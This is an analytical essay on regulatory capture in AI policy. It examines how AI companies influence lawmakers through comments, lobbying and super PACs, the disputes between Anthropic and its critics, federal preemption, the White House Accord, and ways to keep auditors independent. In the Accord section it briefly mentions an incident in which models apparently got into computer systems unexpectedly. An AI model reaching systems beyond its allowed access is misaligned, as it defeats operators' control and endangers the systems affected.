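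Conditions in AI seem to favor this, since developers control so much of the evidence about their models. Yet the most direct evidence so far doesn't fit the simplest account of it. Tran and colleagues collected comments from 40 federal dockets on AI (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information). After removing short comments, duplicates and campaign letters, they used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

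Businesses supplied less evidence than most other groups. Tran and colleagues estimated how many sources a comment of typical length would contain, adjusting for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly. Their estimates are roughly as follows.

| Who wrote the comment | Sources cited in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
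| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal and government sources much more often than the businesses they represent, so companies may leave the more formal arguments to their associations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

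They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as an earlier study had found for food companies, but they found no reliable difference between the groups. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 of the 779 commenters. Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses and nine universities. Efforts to detect information capture should therefore look at individual organisations as well as industry as a whole.

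The study contradicts the idea that companies overwhelm officials with references, but references are a poor measure of the advantage that Wagner described. A developer might write that an evaluation would take six months and cost $20 million, and cite nothing because the figures come from its own engineers. An official can look up a university's journal article but can't easily check the developer's figures. A comment with few sources may be more influential because it is harder to check.

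The study by Tran and colleagues is also a weak test of Wagner's concern about the volume of material, because of two choices that are sensible for a study of citations. It compares comments of equal length, so it doesn't show whether businesses overwhelm agencies by writing longer ones. It also leaves out reports and other supplementary material attached to comments, which is where a company would probably put large amounts of technical detail.

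Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what effect the evidence had on regulators, and many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Public comments also don't include what companies said in private meetings, calls or briefings before an agency opened a docket. Neither Anthropic's draft, which the company gave directly to congressional offices, nor the European workshops would have appeared in this data. Agencies could make such influence easier to find by publishing a log of their meetings with developers, the documents they received and the dates they changed a draft.

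## What company support or opposition shows

Reconstructing how a law was drafted is slow, and the decisive document may be missing. Many people judge an AI law more quickly by checking which companies support or oppose it. Supporters of the law point to the companies that attack it, while critics point to those that praise it.

### The screaming test

Lancieri and Zingales have tried to make industry opposition a test of whether a rule protects consumers. They argue that such a rule must hurt the industry a bit, and that if the industry doesn't complain, the rule is either useless or good for incumbents. They draw the comparison from the mother of one of them, who disinfected her children's wounds with alcohol long after less painful products were available because she took their screaming as a sign that it was working.

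One proposed test measures company opposition to a rule by the number of hostile comments companies file, the money they spend lobbying against the rule, and their donations to candidates who want it repealed. This evidence is appealing because it is available early, whereas economists could properly assess the old controls on American trucking and airlines only after the government had removed them.

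Companies that knew about the test might try to cheat it by not opposing a rule that hurts them, so that officials would think the rule was useless and drop it. Lancieri and Zingales doubt this would work, because every affected company would have to keep quiet at once. Even if they all did, the rule would probably survive, since governments rarely remove a rule that no industry is lobbying against.

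Companies can pretend a law would hurt them more easily than they can feign indifference by staying silent, because one company can complain loudly without the others' help. A developer might denounce a mild reporting law to discourage a stricter one, or to make the mild one look tough.

The story about the alcohol also shows why pain is an unreliable guide, since the gentler disinfectants worked too. A law that makes every developer do what the careful ones already do could protect the public without hurting the careful ones. Companies would also object to a foolish law, such as a pointless requirement to employ fifty safety staff. Lancieri and Zingales ask for more in a full diagnosis of capture: a theory of why it would happen in that industry, evidence that the policy reduced overall welfare and benefited the interest group, and at least one mechanism of influence clearly at work.

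### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some companies stay quiet about a rule because they profit from it. Bruce Yandle's 1983 theory of bootleggers and Baptists explains how such rules gain respectable supporters. Both groups wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for religious reasons and the bootleggers because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists made the public argument without having to meet the bootleggers, and a politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists.

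This explains how a rule can pass, but not whether it is good. To judge a Sunday ban, one would have to know how it affected drinking and how much people minded losing the choice, and one can't learn either from the bootleggers' profits.

Two environmental rules with this sort of backing turned out very differently. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal power stations had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. Environmental groups supported the requirement because they wanted cleaner air, and eastern mining interests supported it because they wanted power companies to keep buying high-sulphur coal. Switching to low-sulphur coal would often have been cheaper. A decade later DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, supported international limits on them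 and was well placed to sell the substitutes. The resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol, is widely considered one of the most successful environmental agreements. The two rules differed in their content, since the scrubber rule imposed an expensive method while the treaty restricted the harmful chemicals themselves.

The R Street Institute, applying Yandle's theory to AI, argues that safety campaigners can use repeated meetings to change how legislators understand an unfamiliar technology. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the audits in Illinois will catch a dangerous model. The alliance between AI companies and safety advocates is also loose. The advocates were among the harshest critics of the federal bill that Anthropic drafted.

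### How much support should change a judgement

Suppose one in five AI laws is captured, and a large developer supports 80 per cent of captured laws and 40 per cent of the others. Out of 100 laws, the developer supports 16 of the 20 that are captured and 32 of the 80 that are not. So 16 of the 48 laws it supports, or one third, are captured.

The developer's support raises the probability that a law is captured from 20 per cent to 33 per cent. That is a reason to read the law more closely, but it is still twice as likely not to be captured. Of the 52 laws the developer does not support, four are captured, so the probability for those laws is lower, at about 8 per cent.

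The result depends heavily on the 40 per cent figure for support of laws that nobody has distorted. A developer may support such a law because it prefers one strict national rule to a dozen different state rules, or because it thinks its support will reassure customers and help it recruit researchers. If it already pays for careful testing, it loses business to rivals that skip the tests, and a law would make them pay too. Its leaders may simply believe that their products are dangerous. R Street adds that companies sometimes help write a rule because they expect a worse one if they stay out.

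| Share of uncaptured laws the developer supports | Probability that a law it supports is captured |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% |

In the last row, the developer supports captured and uncaptured laws equally often, so its support is no evidence either way. The same motives could also make it support captured laws more often, but it already supports 80 per cent of them, so that figure can rise only a little.

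A company that says it wants one national rule may really want a weaker rule, and one that complains about less careful rivals may be trying to raise the costs of rivals that are only smaller. The law's text often shows whether the stated motive is the real one. If the duties apply only to dangerous models, the complaint about careless rivals is believable.

Sincere belief is harder to check, but it helps to know whether someone held the same view before it could make them money. In 2016 Dario Amodei was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research paper about accidents in AI systems. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so Amodei probably did not invent the worry to help the company, though this is not evidence for or against any particular clause Anthropic has asked for since. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been less consistent. In May 2023 he suggested to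 the Senate that a new agency should license powerful models, and two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He may have changed his position because OpenAI had stronger competitors by then, or he may have sincerely changed his mind.

### A divided industry

The screaming test works best when an industry mostly agrees, but companies and investors have formed two camps on AI safety law. Each has a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes both networks. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's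 president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna also made large donations. Public First favours stronger safeguards, and Anthropic is a major backer.

The camps are closer than their advertisements suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both accept some safeguards and differ most over preemption. Even on preemption, Brad Carson, head of Public First Action, the non-profit behind the second network, accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws. Leading the Future also says it supports regulation, but wants Congress to take the lead, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

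When an industry is split over a law, companies' objections can be evidence that the law is captured. In the earlier example, a developer's support raised the probability of capture to one third. Suppose the developer's rivals now object. They would do so perhaps 90 per cent of the time if the law were captured to hurt them, but might still do so 60 per cent of the time if it were not, since companies dislike costs. Their objection therefore raises the probability of capture from 33 per cent to 43 per cent, although under the screaming test it would count as a good sign.

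What an objection to a law suggests depends on who objects and how the law affects them. An objection from a startup that would have to pay for an audit is consistent with the law being an entry barrier. An objection from Meta or Google, which could easily pay for the audit, suggests that the law restrains large developers too. OpenAI's president opposes stricter AI laws, so these laws are hard to explain as a joint project of all the leading developers. One developer could still support them to gain an advantage over the others. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and investors, and both were planning to sell shares to the public in 2026 (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

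### Money for lobbying

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work on AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. The campaign group Issue One compiled the main companies' spending on all federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
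|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta remained the biggest lobbying spender among the large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million. Anthropic's spending has grown much faster, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million a year later (Fortune, 2026).

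These lobbying totals are a poor measure of opposition because American disclosure forms list the subjects a company raised, but not how much it spent on each or whether it supported or opposed a bill. Anthropic's subjects in the second quarter included export controls and cybersecurity as well as AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta also has interests in advertising, privacy and child safety. The totals are evidence against the idea that Anthropic dominates Washington through money, since Meta spent about three times as much in the same quarter.

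### The primary in New York's 12th District

Campaign spending shows more clearly which side a donor is on. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, Stan reports, using figures from the writer Molly White's tracker. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had donated more than $180 million to super PACs and to political groups that don't disclose their donors.

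Anthropic's contribution is hard to classify. By July it had given $20 million to Public First Action on condition that the money be spent on educating the public about AI policy, not on elections. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because the group can then spend more of its other money on campaigning.

The two camps fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026, in which one candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, about a third of its total election spending through the end of that month. According to Stan, Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

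Other totals for the race differ because reporters counted different groups. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts support for Bores at $19 million from all the groups that favour AI safety rules, including You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, who has also invested in Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, uses federal records to put the two main networks' combined total at $21.3 million, which would make Public First's share nearer to $13 million.

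Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by 39 per cent to 35 with most of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes, and he promised on election night not to take his cues from either company, so his win was not a defeat for AI safety law. It is also unclear whether the attacks on Bores worked. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Lasher, the favourite, also had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

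Leading the Future's position on the RAISE Act is more revealing than the result. CNBC reports that the group supports the final law but attacked Bores largely because he had pushed for a tougher one. Governor Hochul's amendments produced the final version. The industry's most hostile camp strongly opposed the earlier version and accepted the amended one, so the amendments probably removed much of what would have hurt the industry.

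This comparison is stronger evidence than the group's opinion of either version alone. The group's donors, ideology and commercial interests were much the same in both cases, so it most likely changed its position because the text changed. That doesn't prove the final Act is useless, because the amendments also brought New York's rules closer to California's, and a group that wants uniform rules would welcome that for its own sake.

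Keeping Bores out of Congress could not repeal a state law, so the size of the attack needs a different explanation. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wants them to fear regulating without the industry's input, while Public First wants them to expect help if they lead. Companies' donations therefore reflect what they fear from future laws as well as how much existing laws hurt them, and the screaming test can't separate the two.

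Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026) says in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that technology super PACs give small sums to near-certain winners, partly to buy loyalty and partly to improve their win rates. In close races, the November results were mixed for Public First and poor for Leading the Future. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest sum on a competitive race, supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost.

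### The exchange between David Sacks and Jack Clark

The best-known accusation of capture in AI policy came a year before those elections. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). 404 Media reports that Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and argued that companies should be open about what they were building and listen to people's concerns.

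David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). The Decoder reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a week later Amodei rebutted the charge and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

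Clark's reply was weak because a company can agree with a government about most things and still try to capture a safety law. Amodei made the better argument that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. But this is not decisive, because some startups train their own models and compete with Anthropic, and a law could burden them while sparing those that buy Anthropic's models.

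State bills and laws give little support to Sacks's claims. State legislators introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in a single year, by R Street's count, and one company can hardly be the main cause of them all. Anthropic had asked California to soften SB 1047, the most contested bill before his post. The revenue thresholds in the state safety laws also limit any direct damage to startups. His claim that the fear is a tactic is about intent, and he offered no evidence for it.

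A more modest version of the charge would be easier to defend. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, has campaigned for similar laws elsewhere, and benefits from its reputation for caution. These facts show influence and a possible motive, which is roughly what the one-third probability in the example represents.

### When the accuser also has an interest

Sacks was a venture capitalist with hundreds of investments in technology companies, many of which might be worth more without state AI laws. Other prominent accusers have had similar interests. Marc Andreessen used Yandle's terms in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, describing the bootleggers as chief executives who wanted a government-protected cartel. His firm invests in AI startups, and he later became one of Leading the Future's largest donors. Also in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google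 DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was then giving away models that strict rules might have limited.

An accusation of capture is an easy way to fight a rule, since it lets a company that wants no regulation present itself as an opponent of corporate power. But a company's self-interest doesn't make its accusation false. A competitor may be the first to notice a harmful clause, because it has the most to lose and pays lawyers to read the bill. If it says that a clause burdens small firms without making any model safer, anyone can check that claim against the text.

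An accuser's financial interest does reduce the value of an accusation made without evidence. Suppose investors who dislike regulation call 90 per cent of captured laws captured, but also 85 per cent of other laws. If a reader starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a law is captured, hearing the accusation raises that only to 21 per cent. Praise from companies that might profit from a law should be discounted in the same way, so a reader who distrusts Anthropic's support because of its commercial interests should also distrust Andreessen's opposition.

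Sacks repeated the charge in September 2026, after Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together and admit outside evaluators to their offices. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by the commentator Erick Erickson in The Alpena News, quotes Sacks's reply that if the companies insisted on their own framework, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". That follows only if no company would ever propose a framework for honest reasons. In the worked example, this assumption would change the 40 per cent to zero, and every law the developer supports would then count as captured.

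Erickson's argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Audits are a fixed cost, whereas legal liability grows with what a product does, and Amodei's essay asked for audits without mentioning product liability. The reasoning about costs is sound. But Illinois requires audits only for developers above a revenue threshold, and in 2024 Anthropic asked California to rely more on liability. The argument would be much stronger against a bill that made small developers pay for audits too.

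Erickson also imagines a federal approval process based on model size that Anthropic could pass but startups could not. Such a process would deserve suspicion, but none of the seven laws and bills in dispute contains one. He considers Meta the most exposed competitor and says its open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A rule that held those models back without a safety reason could well be a product of regulatory capture. But Meta can afford audits, so their cost would not be what held its models back.

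## Capture that weakens or prevents regulation

An industry can use its influence to weaken rules or to stop legislators from making any. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. It leaves a rule less strict than the public interest requires, either in its wording or in how officials apply and enforce it. Most people who accuse AI companies of capture are thinking of entry barriers, such as an approval process that shuts out startups. Corrosive capture may benefit startups as well as incumbents, while the public bears the risk.

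### The signs of corrosion

Corrosive capture is harder to detect than an entry barrier, which is usually visible in a law as, for example, a licence or a cost that small firms can't afford. Corrosive capture leaves gaps in the law, and most gaps could also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example in AI policy | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed scope | The European Code of Practice made discrimination an optional risk | The AI Act's definition of systemic risk may exclude it |
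| Voluntary terms | The White House Accord of September 2026 | Officials wanted something in place before Congress could act |
| Missing enforcement powers | New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases | "Unreasonable risk" was vague |
| Underfunded regulator | CAISI, which tests models for the federal government, gets $10 million a year | Congress keeps many agencies short of money |
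| No law | Newsom vetoed SB 1047 | The bill may have been badly designed |

A test that looks only for strict rules misses all five signs. In a hypothetical set of ten AI bills, companies kill four, weaken three and turn one into a barrier against their rivals, while the other two pass unchanged. A researcher who searches the six enacted laws for strict rules would find one case of industry influence, although companies changed the outcome of eight bills.

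Asking which companies gained an advantage over others doesn't help much either, because a law that demands little of anyone gives nobody an edge. The screaming test is more useful, since under it companies' silence about a weak law counts as a warning. When there is no law at all, the evidence is in failed bills, agency budgets and letters opposing proposals.

### What experts feared in early 2024

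Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU. The experts' main fear was weak rules or none. A former congressional staffer mentioned exemptions for particular companies, and a policy executive at a European think tank described moving duties from the companies that develop models to the businesses that use them. Another European expert pointed to actual attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute threshold.

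Companies' use of AI policy against competitors came up in only three interviews. A think-tank economist saw no sense in worrying that regulation would keep competitors out when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The cost estimates for the state laws support this view.

The experts also said which channels of influence mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
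|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Warning officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding research and supplying computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing experts from outside industry as out of date |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
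| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising money to candidates who oppose regulation |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 | Many companies commenting on one federal framework |

These counts measure what the experts considered important, which may differ from what changed policy. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels, and the sample was small and not random. Still, agenda-setting came up almost four times as often as donations. If the experts were right, the campaign and lobbying totals that journalists can add up leave out much of the industry's influence. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private, so a public endorsement of a law is weaker evidence of support than it seems.

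Most of the experts did not think American policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warned that premature accusations could be confusing or counterproductive. Almost three years later, Congress has still not passed a statute on frontier AI. That fits what the experts feared, but Congress fails to legislate on many subjects and might have failed on this one even without influence from AI companies.

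### Counting capture in news articles

AI Accountability Lab counted 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles. Its 27 patterns of capture range from lobbying and revolving-door hires to exaggerating what AI can do. The total is weaker evidence than it may seem because it combines two very different samples. The researchers drew 25 of the articles from a collection they had built up over ten months of weekly meetings about regulatory capture in the news. All 25 contained capture patterns, which is unsurprising because the researchers had collected them for that reason.

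The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. (An AI Accountability Lab summary describes all 100 articles this way, but in the paper the description applies only to these 75.) Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first sample and 3 per cent of the second, and revolving-door hires in 24 per cent and 5 per cent. The choice of articles therefore greatly affected the count.

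Deciding what counted as a pattern was also difficult. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then agreed on a final list through discussion. One of the most frequent patterns was disregard for existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. Breaking a law may do serious harm, but it is regulatory capture only if the company also gets officials to change the law or stop enforcing it.

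The study is good evidence that journalists reported a wide range of tactics, and it identifies the arguments that went with them. The most common argument, "regulation stifles innovation", appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. But the study can't establish how often capture happens, because that would require a sample of policy decisions, including those in which companies lobbied and lost. Its researchers acknowledge that they did not try to measure the extent of capture, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which may be good advice but isn't supported by the count.

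### Safety work as a reason not to regulate

Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain strict rules. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can instead use safety and privacy techniques to avoid regulation. In their account, evaluations and alignment techniques, which are meant to make models behave as intended, can direct regulators toward voluntary standards that the companies control. They also argue that privacy techniques, such as training on synthetic data, can help a company place its activities outside existing rules.

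Even genuine safety work can help prevent regulation, because a good evaluation can both protect users and persuade a legislator that no law is necessary. It matters whether a company offers its own measures in addition to outside checks or as a substitute for them. In 2025, OpenAI asked California to accept a signature on the European Code instead of compliance with state rules. That was a substitute, though a fairly respectable one, since the company did not write the Code.

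### The campaign to override state laws

The clearest attempt to remove AI rules began in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, although AI Accountability Lab's paper describes the order as "banning state-level AI regulations". The FRONTIER Act would override many state AI laws.

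There is a reasonable public-interest case for a single national rule. A model released in one state is usually available in all of them, so a strict state's rules for developers can affect people elsewhere who had no vote there. Differing rules also cost money without necessarily making anyone safer. If ten states each had a law that cost 200,000 dollars a year to follow, a company with revenue of 50 million would spend 4 per cent of it on compliance, and one with revenue of 10 billion would spend 0.02 per cent. This cost argument is stronger for laws on everyday uses of AI, such as hiring, than for the frontier laws, which share most of their definitions and spare small developers the heavier duties.

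One way to apply Carpenter and Moss's first requirement is to say that preemption serves the public if the federal duties protect people at least as well as the state duties they replace. The 2025 moratorium fails this test because it offered no federal duties. The FRONTIER Act is harder to judge because its audits might protect people better than California's disclosure rules do, but it would prevent states from going further when new dangers appear.

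The second requirement is a shift in policy, and there has been little so far. The moratorium failed, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are still on the books. The threat of a federal lawsuit may have discouraged other states from legislating, but showing this would require examples of bills that sponsors dropped or softened because of the order.

The evidence of industry action is much better, since OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for the order and Leading the Future campaigned for a national rulebook. Their intent is disputed, because a company can want a single rule without wanting a weak one. One test is whether it would accept a national rule as strict as the strictest state's. Sacks's own argument went beyond uniformity and objected to the burden of regulation itself. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that he called unnecessary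 regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" and wanted to clear away "bureaucratic hurdles" from state legislatures.

If Congress passed a moratorium like the one proposed in 2025 after the same companies had lobbied for it, that would be strong evidence of corrosive capture. A preemption clause attached to strict federal audits would be much weaker evidence.

### The White House Accord

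OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text sets out "four layers" of checks, including outside audits and supervision by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also told reporters the companies would be "policing each other".

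The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The last commitment is weaker still. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January.

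Voluntary terms can still serve the public. The six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while many duties under the Illinois law don't begin until 2028. Companies can also try out a control before legislators make it compulsory, and drop it if it doesn't work. The technical controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, as happened in July. But a company may leave when compliance becomes expensive, which is probably when the public most needs it to stay. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

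The accusation of capture rests on events in the preceding weeks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. White House officials wanted this body to test advanced models before companies released them widely, according to 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected in a call with Trump in the week of 17 August.

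Accounts differ on who placed the call. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) says that Trump called Zuckerberg, who did not ask him to drop the plan but wanted appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, says Zuckerberg called Trump. Stan reports that about five weeks later Zuckerberg pitched the Accord at a state dinner for the Chinese president and then drafted it. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, attributes the account of the Accord's origins to one unnamed source.

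If these reports are accurate, they are unusually good evidence of industry action, because the head of a large developer objected to a regulator and then wrote the text of a voluntary alternative. The Accord is also closer to what the industry wants than compulsory tests before release. But the testing body was only a proposal, and it came from the head of another large developer. The Accord is a small gain for the public compared with having no federal terms at all.

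Causation is the weakest part of the case. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Officials with that preference might have chosen voluntary terms regardless of what Zuckerberg said. Constantin reports that Washington's earlier proposals for binding AI reviews had also ended up voluntary. The reports also don't show that Zuckerberg thought the Accord would be worse for the public than a regulator.

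How companies and officials use the Accord next may be better evidence. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations". If the signatories cite the Accord in 2027 as a reason to drop the FRONTIER Act's audits or to challenge those in Illinois, they will be using a voluntary promise to prevent a binding rule. If they support a law that makes the same promises compulsory, the charge of capture will look much weaker.

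### Remedies, and how industry could capture them

Repeal, the remedy Stigler's theory suggests, makes sense when companies have turned a law into an entry barrier that does more harm than good. It is a poor remedy for corrosive capture, because it would give companies that worked to weaken a law more of what they wanted.

**Private governance.** Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a central regulator would attract lobbying from more than AI companies. AI may threaten the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media firms, and a single agency would give them one place to lobby for restrictions. Ball proposes that a government commission license several competing private bodies. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm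 caused by users' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient body. As a safeguard, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the legal protection of every developer it had certified. If a lenient body saves a developer 5 million dollars a year, and losing the protection would cost 100 million, the threat deters the developer only if it believes the yearly chance of revocation is above 5 per cent. The threat also becomes less believable as a lenient body grows, because revoking its licence could expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball admits that revocation is a blunt instrument, and suggests limits on hiring from industry to keep the bodies independent.

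Any system in which companies pay their own evaluators has a similar weakness. Experts told Wei and colleagues that AI auditors may have perverse incentives and that they mix with company staff at events. There is good evidence from pollution auditing that the method of payment matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The Accord's signatories are to hire their own auditors, but a government could collect the same fees and assign the auditors itself.

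Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They doubt that a FINRA for AI could do the job alone, because the real FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to the SEC. They note that the campaign group Better Markets finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support.

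An AI regulator funded by industry would also depend on far fewer companies than FINRA does. More than 3,000 financial firms fund FINRA, so it can usually offend one of them without putting much of its budget at risk. If the Accord's six signatories funded an AI body equally, each would supply a sixth of its budget. FINRA also has little role in approving new investment products, whereas the proposed AI body would test models before release, when a single decision could be worth a great deal to a company.

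A government agency would not depend on fees in this way, but companies could still weaken it by lobbying Congress to cut its budget. Ball points out that the bureau enforcing export controls on AI chips has lacked money despite support from both parties. A broad remit might help, because an agency that also dealt with search engines and data brokers would hear from companies with conflicting interests, but a broad remit would also give more industries a reason to seek influence.

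**Safeguards inside the process.** Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for auditors and researchers, and earlier access for outside groups, because the most important choices are often made before a bill is drafted. They also cite proposals for public advocates, officials who argue the public's side before an agency. These measures would help most against information capture. However, a governor could appoint an advocate who sympathises with the industry or leave the post empty, and independent funders have their own aims. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure rules would be enough, and one thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly.

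These safeguards would be harder to undermine if a statute fixed the fees that pay for them and let outside groups sue when an agency failed to act. Several enforcers would also help, because a company that won over one regulator would still face the others. California, New York and Illinois now provide some of that protection for frontier AI, and federal preemption could remove it.
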